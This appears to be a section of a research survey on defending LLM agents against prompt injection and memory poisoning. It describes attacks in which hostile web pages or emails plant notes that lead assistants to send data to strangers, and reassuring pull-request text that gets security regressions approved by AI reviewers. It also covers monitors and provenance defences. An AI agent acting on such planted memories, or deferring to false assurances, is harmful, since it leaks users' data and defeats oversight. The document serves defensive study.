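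The supplier case is starker because there is only one answer. Suppose the report has a single field, `reliable`, which takes yes or no. The supplier is a fraudulent company registered last month, but its website claims twenty years in business, a quality certificate and hundreds of satisfied customers. The reader accepts these claims and returns "yes". The quarantine works as designed, because the report contains one bit and no instruction, but the planner still orders the chairs and pays the deposit.

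Now suppose the designer removes that field and asks for observations, which are statements that someone else can check without trusting the reader. The reader returns the company's registration number, the founding year the website claims, the certificate number and the address of the page where each appears. The purchasing department wrote its criteria before anyone opened the website. Ordinary software looks up the registration number in the official register and checks the certificate with the issuing body. The register shows that the company is one month old, which contradicts the claimed founding year, so the order stops. Nobody can check the customers' praise, so the criteria give it no weight.

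The reader can still affect the result in this version. It could report a number belonging to a genuine company, so the criteria should also require the company's name and the holder of its bank account to match the register. It could also leave out a page saying that deposits are non-refundable. No lookup will reveal an omission, so a missing answer should count as unknown and never as a pass. A persuasive web page alone would not satisfy every criterion, though a patient fraudster with a real company and a real certificate might.

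The bug-fixing agent already works partly this way. A file and line number point to code that another model can inspect. A hostile report could still describe a working security check as faulty, and the agent might then weaken it, but the model can at least read the code before deciding.

### Does a verdict sway the next reader?

Passing on judgements would do less harm if recipients reconsidered them. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this when looking for security flaws in code. They gave eight models identical code and varied only the accompanying text. In one test, they told the models in the prompt that an automated security analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". The samples were 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions (self-contained pieces of a program) and 435 harmless counterparts.

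Llama 3.3 flagged 41 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions when the label was "VULNERABLE" than when it was "SAFE". The gap was 28 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.2 and Mistral Small 3 flagged about 9 points fewer under the "VULNERABLE" label. When the prompt stated more mildly that the code had or hadn't passed its security checks, the statement made little difference to GPT-5.2's results, but Mistral flagged 22 points more when the prompt said the code hadn't passed.

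The labels didn't make the models better at telling vulnerable code from harmless code. False alarms on harmless functions rose by 45 points for Llama 3.3 and 32 for Claude, slightly more than real detections did. Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob that changes how readily a model flags code.

A bare label offers nothing to check, so a specific claim might fare better. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Their analyser lists the risky operations in a function and the checks that protect each one. They then asked models to audit vulnerable functions and the repaired versions of the same functions under six conditions:

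- no notes
- all the true notes
- only true notes about the operations that the repair affected
- only true notes about other operations
- a false assurance that the missing check exists (vulnerable versions only)
- a false alarm that an existing check is missing (repaired versions only)

Reading the function carefully was enough to refute any of the false notes. The study covered 916 pairs of functions, eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, and 16,572 audits.

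Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only about two points. False notes hurt or helped depending on what they claimed. The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. It correctly cleared 67% of the repaired functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms, because the alarm led it to look for the check, which it then found.

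Accuracy is a poor measure of this deference, since a model that flags nearly everything can't flag much more. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes:

assurance shift = P(safe verdict | false assurance) − P(safe verdict | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable verdict | false alarm) − P(vulnerable verdict | true notes)

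If notes only turned a model's response up or down, the assurance shift and the alarm shift would be equal. In seven models that the researchers had not used to develop the measure, the assurance shift averaged +0.11 and the alarm shift −0.06. The average difference was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of the seven models, by up to 19 points, but false alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

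The models seem to have accepted assurances mainly because they didn't check them against the code. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When prompted separately to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the claims in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false assurances. Liu and Gao suggest that models search when told something is missing but stop searching when told it is present. They acknowledge that their design can't fully separate this effect from a difference in difficulty, since it is easier to find a check that exists in the code than to establish that there isn't one.

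### A checkable claim still needs checking

These results complicate the advice to pass on observations. Each false assurance was specific and cited a line of code that didn't contain the claimed check. Printing that line next to the claim didn't help the models notice the contradiction. Rewording each assurance as something "to verify" raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions used to choose that wording, but only from 38% to 45% on a fresh set, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

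Moving the check into a separate step worked better. A first call to the model compared each claim with the code, and the audit then received a list of the claims the code contradicted. Liu and Gao tested this on new functions, with the terms of the test fixed beforehand. It raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. Alibaba's qwen-plus gained six points, which could have been chance. During development, listing the contradicted claims had also worked better than silently removing them.

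For the purchasing assistant, this means a registration number and a page address offer no protection until part of the system looks up the number. Software should do the lookup every time, whether or not a model flags anything suspicious.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The audits covered short C and C++ functions in isolation, mostly by models with extended reasoning turned off, and the false notes were artificial. In the final test set, false assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection rate by six points, which could be due to chance. In an unplanned analysis, Liu and Gao pooled three sets of functions for deepseek-chat and two for qwen-plus and found a drop of eight points for each model.

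### When a verdict is worth passing on

An earlier verdict can be good evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, and a scanner catches 90% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 vulnerable functions and 90 harmless ones, so a flagged function has a 50% chance of being vulnerable. Of the 820 it doesn't flag, 10 are vulnerable, or about 1.2%. A reviewer who never saw the scanner's verdicts would start from a 10% chance for every function.

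Shahriar and colleagues accept that a model might sensibly take an earlier verdict into account. They attached both labels to every function, so the labels carried no information about the code, but the models couldn't know that. An unsure reviewer who trusts a scanner would reasonably flag more code, both vulnerable and safe, after a "vulnerable" verdict. The better evidence of bias is that models which changed their verdict to "vulnerable" often described a flaw that the code didn't have, which shows that they relied on the label instead of analyzing the code.

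Withholding sound assurances can also make detection worse. When Liu and Gao removed every assurance from the true notes, deepseek-chat's detection rate fell by 10 points.

A verdict deserves weight when its source has a known error rate and the attacker can't influence what the source reads. An official register's record that a company has been dissolved meets that standard, as does a bank's confirmation that the name on an account matches. A quarantined reader's verdict on a supplier's website doesn't, because even a reader that was right about 95% of ordinary suppliers could be wrong about every website designed to fool it.

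### What observations cost

Someone has to decide in advance which observations the planner will need. Jacob and colleagues set aside 52 bug reports for development and did considerable testing on them before settling on a format for the bug-fixing agent. The recipient also has more work to do. Separate verification roughly doubled the number of model calls in the code audits, and the purchasing department has to write criteria and maintain access to the registers it relies on.

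Some tasks require judgement. Whether a review is sarcastic or a customer's email is angry can't be looked up in a register, and a designer who asks only for countable facts will get a poor answer. In such cases it helps to limit what the judgement can decide. The judge in the bug-fixing agent has read a possibly hostile report, but it can only choose among three plans written by a model that hasn't read it. That choice carries about 1.6 bits of information, and the worst the judge can do is pick the worst plan. A yes or no on paying a deposit carries less information but can do more damage, so the company might have a person read the quotations and the lookup results before it pays.

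## How can long-term memory be kept clean?

The labels CaMeL attaches to values protect only a single task. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out the same limit in Fides, which enforces its labels while the agent plans but doesn't keep them when the agent saves a note. In a later session, the agent treats the unlabeled note as its own work.

Lin and colleagues divide a memory's life into stages, and a defence can act at any of them. The table applies a simplified version of their stages to Louck's backup case, in which a web page caused the assistant to save an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger.

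| Stage | In the backup case | Possible defences |
|---|---|---|
| Written | The assistant saves its note | Check the note, label its source, or hold it until someone confirms it |
| Stored | The note sits unread for weeks | Separate stores, expiry dates |
| Retrieved | A question about backups brings the note up | Rank or filter notes by source |
| Used | The assistant tries to email the customer list | Refuse actions that rest on untrusted notes |
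| Deleted | Someone removes the note | Find its copies and anything derived from it |

### What access does an attacker need?

Early studies of memory poisoning gave the attacker a lot of access. In AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024), the attacker could write entries directly into the store that the agent searches. Lin and colleagues report that these attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time, although the hostile entries made up less than 0.1% of the store. In MINJA (Dong et al., 2025), the attacker could only send the agent ordinary queries, but still got it to save malicious records. However, a stranger usually can't query someone else's personal assistant either.

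Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an attacker who could only send the user an email or a calendar invitation. They loaded five memory systems with notes from a simulated working week, ran each system with four language models, and tried 16 attacks five times each. One hostile email said that a colleague's address had changed. Later the user made an ordinary request, such as asking the assistant to email that colleague. The assistants stored the hostile content about 98% of the time. On average, the poisoned memory then changed the assistant's behaviour about 60% of the time.

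The memory's design affected the activation rate, which was lowest, at 28%, for ExpeL running on a small Llama model. ExpeL stores records of earlier attempts at tasks, and Torres and colleagues suggest that the model treats these as examples rather than facts. They also tried a standard prompt injection from AgentDojo. The systems stored it about as often, but it changed behaviour in later sessions at most 16.7% of the time, partly because the systems rarely retrieved it, as its wording didn't match the user's later requests.

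*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tests how long the effects of one hostile text can last. The benchmark contains 155 series of tasks, some with as many as 60 sessions. The attacker only adds text to a single tool result. Each later session starts with a fresh context, so the text can affect it only through memory. All five memory systems tested were vulnerable. When a model refined the text using a description of the target memory system, attack success rose by roughly 2% to 31%.

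These are all laboratory results, and none of the studies measures how often attackers succeed against real users. Unit 42's attack on a travel assistant, described earlier, did run on a commercial Amazon service, and Yang and colleagues say that threat reports from Microsoft's Defender researchers and the security company Socket highlight the same risk.

### Checking a note before saving it

The earliest place to stop a poisoned memory is at the point of writing. Torres and colleagues built a system called AM-Sentry, which has a model score each candidate memory before the agent may save it. The middle of its three settings uses four scores between 0 and 1:

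- *o*, how identifiable the origin is (1.0 for a statement by the user, 0.2 for an untrusted email)
- *r*, how reliable the information seems
- *t*, the type of content (1.0 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact details, 0 for a fact)
- *u*, how useful the memory is likely to be

Ordinary software then calculates

usefulness = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

vulnerability = *t* × (1 − *o*)

and admits the memory if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction from an untrusted email has a vulnerability of 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the software rejects it. A false claim that a colleague has a new address counts as contact details, and its vulnerability is only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. A false fact has a vulnerability of zero wherever it came from. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, this setting still admitted between 70% and 84% of the hostile memories in the tests, which used politely worded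 messages with no direct orders.

In the strictest setting, a model answers seven questions about each memory, including whether it could redirect communications and whether it contradicts other memories. A second model then checks the scores and source details for signs that the hostile text manipulated the first model. This setting admitted an average of 15% of the hostile memories with three of the four models, but 77% with the small Llama model, which had trouble with the format.

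AM-Sentry can also screen memories again when the agent retrieves them. With this screen and the strictest write check, an average of less than 12% of attacks succeeded from start to finish on three models, and 20% did on Llama. Scores on ordinary questions fell only slightly. However, the attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence, and Torres and colleagues say they chose the weights in the formulas by intuition.

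Filters built to detect prompt injection did much worse on the same messages. One trained filter, DataFilter, caught none of them. A second method, which prompts ChatGPT to look for injections, caught 85% of the messages phrased as orders but only 6% of the polite ones.

### Why the wording gives so little away

False memories can harm an agent even when they contain no suspicious request. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plain false statements to a standard test of agent memory. One was a record of a conversation in which the assistant tells the user they have 15 Spotify playlists when they have 20. The false records made up 1.2% of the memories, and the agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

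The memory system under attack, Aegis, has a four-stage filter that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless text chosen to look suspicious. The filter blocked none of the 360 false records. Karunanidhi argues that a better filter would miss them too, because only the number in each record is wrong, and a filter would need the right answer to detect that. The agent keeps a memory because it doesn't have that answer anywhere else. Aegis is his own company's product, so he had little incentive to report this result.

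Paraphrasing, as in the backup case, removes further clues. When a system condenses long records into short memories, the trigger for a harmful action can survive while the openly malicious wording disappears, according to *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026). The remaining text can pass for company policy, since companies sometimes have rules about where to send customer data.

Louck tested whether adjusting a content filter could solve this. A model scored each memory for maliciousness, and he varied the score at which the system would block it. The test covered three models, 27 legitimate actions and 81 attacks that used rewritten or otherwise disguised memories. At the loosest setting that stopped at least 95% of the attacks, the system allowed only a third of the legitimate actions. When he loosened it enough to allow all of them, about 26% of the attacks got through.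 The scores of the disguised and legitimate memories overlapped, so no cut-off separated them.

### Ranking memories by source

If a memory's text doesn't reveal whether it is safe, the system can consider its source. Aegis records the channel through which each memory arrived and ranks memories by a weighted sum of their similarity to the user's question and the system's trust in their source. Karunanidhi found that this method, called trust-aware retrieval, failed in two opposite ways.

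With the weights used in the released product, trust could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The false records had gained 0.32 in similarity by repeating the wording of the questions, so they still ranked above the true ones. Accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with no defence.

He then raised the weight on trust, so that an untrusted memory lost 0.245 points. A perfect match with the question could earn only 0.45 points, so an untrusted memory had to be about 0.54 (0.245/0.45) more similar to the question than a trusted one to rank above it, and few are. This worked as long as the trusted memories contained the answers. In a test where most of the untrusted material was harmless, accuracy rose from 32% to 70%. But when the true answers came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded all of them in all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

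A web research assistant usually gets its answers from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works for this kind of formula, because one large enough to stop an attacker also shuts out everything else from the same channel. He suggests limiting how many of the retrieved memories may come from untrusted sources, so that untrusted memories neither crowd out trusted ones nor disappear completely, but he hasn't built this.

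### Tying authority to origin

Ranking determines which memories the agent sees. Louck's proposal, TMA-NM, instead lets the agent read everything but limits what each memory can cause it to do. A monitor, which is ordinary software between the agent, its memory and its tools, gives each item a level of authority based on its origin. Items from the user or a trusted tool may justify an action. The agent's own notes may inform its answers. Outside content may not justify any action with real consequences, such as making a payment or sending data out.

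Derived items inherit the lowest authority among their sources. In the backup case, it would work like this:

1. The assistant opens the web page, and the monitor labels the text as untrusted.
2. The assistant writes its note. The note draws on the page, so it inherits the untrusted label however harmless it sounds.
3. Weeks later, the user asks about backups. The assistant reads the note and tries to send the customer list to the address in it.
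4. The monitor traces the address to the untrusted note and checks whether at least two independent trusted sources confirm it. None do.
5. The monitor asks the user to approve this particular email. Without that approval, the customer list stays where it is.

Steps 4 and 5 contain the only two ways to raise authority. The trusted sources have to be independent, meaning that different organisations or departments run them and they don't draw on the same data. A company's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank would qualify, but ten web pages repeating the same address would not. Adding a claim to a page that the finance department has verified it also has no effect, because the monitor checks only the page's origin. The user's approval applies once, to one tool and one exact value, so an attacker can't obtain approval for one address and then substitute another.

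The inheritance rule also covers tool results. Suppose the assistant copies the stranger's address into a search of the customer database, and the database returns it in the result. The address now appears to come from a trusted tool. The monitor prevents this by giving the result the lowest authority of anything that went into the search.

Louck compared this design with his own versions of three other kinds of defence, using eight models. The figures are the shares of attacks that led to a harmful action:

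| Defence | Direct attack | Disguised attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking derivation, trusting unclear cases | 0% | 47% |
| Tracking flow within one session | 84% | 68% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% |

The disguised attacks used the agent's own summaries, repetition by trusted tools, and false corroboration from several planted items. Every defence, including origin-bound authority, allowed all legitimate actions confirmed by trusted sources. In a separate test without the steps for raising authority, still no attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%, so those steps make the design usable.

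The monitor also stopped all the attacks when Louck attached it to Mem0, a memory framework that companies use in their products and that rewrites what it stores. Without the monitor, half of the 96 attempts succeeded. But Louck designed the defence, the main benchmark and the versions of the rival defences, so someone else still needs to repeat the comparison.

### What the proof covers

Louck also checked the design mathematically. Write *D*(*x*) for the authority that a defence gives to memory *x*, on a scale that runs from untrusted through agent to trusted. Let *t* be any sequence of the three disguises. He calls a defence non-malleable if

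*D*(*t*(*x*)) ≤ *D*(*x*)

for every memory *x* and every sequence *t*. In other words, disguising a memory can never raise its authority.

He described the system in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system moves from one state to another, and used a model checker, a program that examines every state the model can reach. In the model, a defence that relied on content, or on a record of derivation that rewriting could erase, always left a path to a harmful action, in which the system stored untrusted text, paraphrased it and acted on it. The model checker also found a violation when the system did not label text with its origin as it wrote the text to memory. It found no violations in any of the 3,270 reachable states when the system used origin-bound authority.

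The model is small, with three memory slots, at most two sessions, and a threshold of two trusted sources. To extend the result, Louck used the model checker to show that no single step can turn a safe state into an unsafe one, then argued by hand that this holds for any number of memories and sessions. He acknowledges that a complete machine-checked proof for systems of any size doesn't exist yet.

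The proof also depends on assumptions that real systems may not meet. The monitor must label every item's origin correctly, which requires it to authenticate the channel each item arrives through. The attacker must not control the channel the user uses to give approval, and the trusted sources must be independent. When Louck let the attacker control two independent sources, attacks succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three sources brought the success rate back to zero.

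The hardest assumption to meet may be that the monitor can trace a value to the memory it came from. An agent could assemble an address from fragments in several notes without passing them through any tool. Louck lists this as an open problem and suggests labels that stay attached to each value, as in CaMeL.

The monitor takes about 1.3 microseconds to make each decision, while asking a model to judge the content takes roughly two seconds. This doesn't count the time users spend answering approval requests.

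Like CaMeL's policies, origin-bound authority doesn't stop false claims from influencing the agent's advice. The monitor can only make sure that a claim from an untrusted memory appears with its source.

### MemLineage and the missing parent

Ouyang and Hou published a similar system, MemLineage, a month before Louck's. Whoever writes a memory (the user, the agent or a tool) signs it with a cryptographic key, and every entry is recorded in a log that nobody can secretly alter. The signatures prove who wrote an entry, but on their own they wouldn't help in the backup case, because the assistant really did write the note.

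MemLineage therefore also records which earlier items were in the agent's context when it wrote each memory. These items are the memory's parents. Each link has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the new entry, and the operator sets a threshold τ. Every item has a risk level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new memory *c* takes the highest level among its strong parents:

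risk(*c*) = max { risk(*p*) : *p* is a parent of *c* and *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }

Before a sensitive tool call, a gate checks whether any important value depends on an untrusted memory. If one does, the gate can block the call, prompt the user, remove the memory and let the agent try again, or replace the value with one from a trusted source. For instance, if a poisoned note changes the account number on a payment, the gate can restore the number from the genuine bill.

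MemLineage's weak point is that it treats a memory as trusted when no link is strong enough. Suppose an agent summarises a hostile page, later summarises that summary, and so on. A model that judges influence might give the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 70% of the one before, so the next four weights would be 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth link is too weak, and the fifth summary becomes trusted. A higher threshold would make this happen sooner, even though it sounds stricter.

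Louck cites this default as the reason that tracking derivation fails, and his comparison assumed that rewriting would break the link, but some versions of MemLineage keep it. In the simplest setting, everything in the agent's context counts as a parent with a weight of 1, and Ouyang and Hou found that the risk level then persisted through all five steps of their test. The protection still fails if the agent writes a memory with no recorded parents. An optional strict mode blocks sensitive actions based on such memories, but it also blocks a reminder that the user saved directly, unless the user confirms it again.

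When Louck set his own version of derivation tracking to refuse all unclear cases, the success rate of attacks through the agent's summaries fell from 78% to zero. Attacks through trusted tools still succeeded 74% of the time, and the system no longer allowed any legitimate actions whose source was unclear.

Despite this dispute, both designs record each memory's origin when it is written, let the agent read untrusted memories, and intervene only when the agent tries to do something risky. Louck's main addition is a way for independent sources to confirm outside information, while MemLineage is better at repairing an action that is mostly legitimate.

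Most of the evidence for MemLineage comes from scripted tests without a live model. In those tests, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, and the full system stopped all three. In a small test with live models, an undefended agent running gpt-5.3-codex carried out the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials and the protected agent in none, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate of up to 16% for the protected agent. Saving a memory took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved memories took about 0.7 milliseconds. Having a model judge the weights would add another model call to every save.

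How finely the system applies its labels also matters. If one untrusted memory in the context blocks every sensitive action, the agent can do very little. Ouyang and Hou compared this rule with one that checks each value in a tool call separately, on 13 legitimate actions whose contexts mixed trusted and untrusted material. The broad rule allowed none of the actions, while checking each value separately allowed or repaired nine and blocked every value the attacker had supplied. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* also ties the source record to each argument of a tool call, so that one memory's authority doesn't extend to values from another.

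### Separate stores, expiry and deletion

An operator can also limit how far a poisoned memory spreads. Lin and colleagues list principal-scoped retrieval as one of their requirements for memory systems, meaning that a search returns only the records that the requesting person or agent is allowed to use. Without it, a note that one employee's assistant saved from a web page could enter the company's shared memory, where other assistants would treat it as established knowledge.

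Keeping a separate memory store for each project similarly limits the spread of a poisoned note. If the assistant had kept its notes on backup services in a store for that project alone, a question about backups in the payroll project wouldn't have retrieved the poisoned note. The same question in the original project still would have, because separation doesn't clean the store that the attacker reached. The agent also loses useful connections between projects.

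Consumer assistants commonly let users make some of these choices, through memory that stays within one project, a list of saved memories to review and delete, and temporary chats that don't use memory. Researching the backup services in a temporary chat would have protected the company, because the assistant wouldn't have saved the note, but it wouldn't have saved the comparison either. Ouyang and Hou simulated a system that withholds all memories during the later session. The system stopped all three kinds of attack but failed all four of the ordinary tasks, which needed the memories. A list of saved memories helps only if the user can spot a bad one, and the user might miss the backup note because it would look like the assistant's own advice.

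An expiry date helps only if the memory expires before it does damage. In tests without a defence, Louck put zero to eight unrelated sessions between the poisoning and the user's request, and attacks succeeded 51% to 61% of the time across that range. Some systems keep the memories the agent uses most and drop the rest. Lin and colleagues warn that this can preserve hostile entries and discard legitimate ones, since an attacker can write a memory to match common requests.

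A poisoned memory can also remain in the store past its expiry date if the agent copies it. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the original entry stays in the store, from propagation, in which the agent writes the hostile content into new or existing entries. For example, if an agent follows a poisoned note and forwards an invoice to a stranger, it may record that it forwards invoices to this address, and the next session can retrieve that record instead of the note. Lin and colleagues describe an attack called Zombie Agents that renews itself through such updates. An expiry date should therefore count from when the original source arrived and apply to everything derived from it. The system can enforce this only if it has recorded which entries came from which source. It needs the same record to delete a poisoned note completely or roll the store back to an earlier state.

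### What the defences cost when nobody attacks

Most of an agent's memories are harmless, so a defence spends nearly all its time processing harmless ones. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the drawbacks of four defences using ordinary conversations between people, with no attack present. The agent read 750 turns of conversation and answered 255 questions about them. Bhowmik ran each test three times.

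A model that checked each turn before the agent saved anything blocked only 0.4% of turns. A model that checked each memory at retrieval dropped 2.2% of memories. Because the agent retrieved ten memories for each question, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A reviewer examined 50 of the dropped memories and found a good reason for removing only two. The model at retrieval had less information than the one that checked turns before saving, because it saw only a short extract without the conversation it came from.

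Neither check measurably reduced the accuracy of the answers, though the test could have missed a drop of a few percentage points. The agent could often answer from the other nine memories when one was missing. However, average accuracy can stay high even if the missing memory is a critical one, such as a user's allergy. All four defences together used 4.5% more tokens.

Bhowmik's study provides little evidence about source labels. Its provenance check was designed to block anything that didn't come from the user, but the test data labeled every turn as the user's, so the check never blocked anything. Karunanidhi's results suggest that an assistant that reads email and web pages would trigger it very often.

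Origin-bound authority avoids much of this loss by blocking actions instead of memories. However, the monitor has to ask the user for approval when outside information leads to a sensitive action and fewer than two trusted sources confirm it. A large company may have a supplier register, a contract database and a bank that confirms account names. A person booking a holiday probably has none of these, so every payment based on a web page would need approval. Louck hasn't measured how often this would happen. Frequent requests would lead to the careless clicking that Willison warned about, and the user could then approve the stranger's address. Asking only about payments, permission changes and sending data outside the company would reduce their number, and each request should show the exact address and the web page it first came from.

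## Does a reviewer judge better without seeing the author's account?

Several memory defences end by asking a person or a second model to approve an action. This reviewer usually sees the agent's explanation next to the action, and a contaminated agent can give a persuasive explanation for a harmful step. Blind evaluation would hide that explanation. Much of the evidence on whether this helps comes from models that review code for security flaws, because researchers can compare each verdict with a known flaw.

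### Blinding in medicine and forensic science

Blind tests in medicine go back at least to 1784, when a French royal commission that included Benjamin Franklin and Antoine Lavoisier investigated "animal magnetism", an invisible force that its practitioners claimed could cure illness. The commissioners found that blindfolded people felt the force when they believed someone was directing it at them, whether or not anyone was. Modern drug trials often blind both the patients and the doctors who measure the results. In a Canadian trial of multiple sclerosis treatments, some of the neurologists examining the patients knew who had received which treatment and others didn't. Noseworthy and colleagues reported in 1994 that the neurologists who knew saw a benefit from one treatment, while the blinded neurologists saw none in the same patients.

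Forensic scientists took up the idea later. In 2006 Dror, Charlton and Péron showed each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier in a real case. The researchers told them that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identification, and four of the five no longer called their pair a match.

A forensic examiner can't stay blind throughout, because the job is to compare evidence with a suspect. Krane and colleagues therefore proposed sequential unmasking in 2008. A DNA analyst first interprets the crime scene sample, which may be faint or contain several people's DNA, and writes down which genetic markers it shows. The analyst sees the suspect's profile only after that, and the record shows any later change to the first reading.

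Code review differs from a drug trial because a developer's explanation can help a reviewer understand the code, while knowing which treatment a patient received doesn't help anyone measure the patient's reflexes.

### How reassurance changes a code review

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, measured how much a reviewing model's verdict depends on what the prompt tells it to expect. They took 247 files with a known security flaw and 250 files in which developers had repaired one, all from real open-source projects. The differences were small: half the files had more than 700 lines, and most repairs changed five lines or fewer. Six models judged all 497 files under five prompts, which set the same task but introduced the code differently:

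- no comment about its security (the neutral prompt)
- a suggestion that it might contain vulnerabilities
- a firm statement that it contained a particular type of vulnerability
- a suggestion that it was secure
- a firm statement that it was free of particular types of vulnerability

The table compares the neutral prompt with the firm reassurance. The last column is the percentage of vulnerable files flagged plus the percentage of repaired files cleared, minus 100. A perfect reviewer would score 100, and one that flagged every file or guessed at random would score about zero.

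| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral → reassured | Repaired files cleared, neutral → reassured | Score, neutral → reassured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 3.2% → 98.0% | 0.4 → 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% → 8.5% | 31.6% → 94.8% | 0.0 → 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 4.8% → 50.8% | 1.6 → 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% → 79.4% | 7.2% → 33.6% | 2.7 → 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 4.3% → 45.1% | 1.7 → 20.6 |
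| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 12.0% → 28.8% | 7.7 → 17.6 |

Reassurance mainly changed how readily the models flagged files, much as the "SAFE" and "VULNERABLE" labels did in the tests by Shahriar and colleagues. All six models cleared more files, both vulnerable and repaired. Detection rates alone therefore exaggerate the damage to some models. GPT-4o-mini went from catching nearly every vulnerable file to catching 9 of 247, but with the neutral prompt it had also flagged nearly every repaired file, so its verdicts carried almost no information to begin with.

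The higher scores under reassurance don't show that the models became better at finding flaws. A reviewer that flags nearly everything scores close to zero even if it has some ability to tell the files apart, because it barely uses that ability. Psychologists separate ability from readiness with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of vulnerable files flagged) − z(share of repaired files flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For Opus 4.5, d′ is 0.54 with the neutral prompt and 0.66 with reassurance. Sonnet 4.5 has the largest rise in the score, and its d′ rises from 0.23 to 0.57. With about 250 files of each kind, either difference could be due to chance.

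The strength of the wording mattered too. The milder suggestion that the code was secure lowered detection by 54 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 23 for GPT-4o-mini, but by less than two points for the other four models. Warnings that the code contained a flaw had little effect on most of the models, which already flagged almost everything. More recent models still tend to flag code as vulnerable. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 64.7% of all samples and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 60%, and every frontier model had a false positive rate of at least 15%.

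### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A model can flag a vulnerable file without finding the vulnerability. Alexopoulos and colleagues compared the models' explanations with the actual repairs. With the neutral prompt, Opus 4.5 named the real flaw in 54.0% of the vulnerable files it flagged, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 42.4%. The other flags were mostly for unrelated problems. With firm reassurance, the shares rose to 61.5% for Opus 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.5.

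Multiplying these shares by the detection rates gives the proportion of all vulnerable files in which each model found the real flaw. Opus 4.5 found it in about 52% of files with the neutral prompt and 55% with reassurance, and Sonnet 4.5 in 41% and 44%. Reassurance therefore seems to have made these two models drop mostly flags that were right by accident. GPT-4o-mini, however, identified only 8 of the 247 flaws under reassurance.

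The figures for repaired files also need correcting. A repaired file can still contain another flaw, so some apparent false alarms may be correct. The researchers checked 240 flags on repaired files by hand and found that a quarter pointed to genuine defects, which the developers later fixed. The proportion was 57.5% for Opus 4.5, so its clearance rate of 12.0% makes it look more prone to false alarms than it was. Some of the extra files it cleared under reassurance probably contained real bugs. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the later fixes in their training data.

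### Hiding the description

Developers usually submit a code change as a pull request, so the reviewer sees the code along with a description of the change, short notes called commit messages and any comments within the code. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested two widely used review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, on 33 changes that each undid an earlier security fix in one of 20 real projects. The tools rejected 29 of the 33 when the description and commit message only listed the changed files, but approved 32 when the descriptions were reassuring.

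The researchers then hid the author's account from the reviewer in stages:

| What the reviewer could not see | Claude Code approved | CodeRabbit approved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |
| Description | 5 of 17 | 11 of 16 |
| Description and commit message | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| Description and code comments | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| All three | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |

Hiding the description restored detection in 16 of the 32 affected cases, and hiding the commit messages and comments as well restored it in 12 more. The tools had also approved the last four changes without any reassuring text, so framing can't explain them. One affected only a setup that the software's developers advise against, and the researchers traced the other three to a fault in CodeRabbit.

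Partial blinding can fail. Commit messages alone were enough to get one vulnerable change past CodeRabbit, and comments alone were enough for another. A harness that hides an author's account therefore has to find every place the author could have written it, including the project's history and the web, which review agents of this kind can search.

The test gives good evidence that blinding removes the effect of a misleading account, since approvals fell back to exactly the level without one. But all 33 changes were harmful, so the results don't show how many sound changes from honest developers a blinded reviewer would reject or misunderstand.

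### Who wrote it, and what comes first

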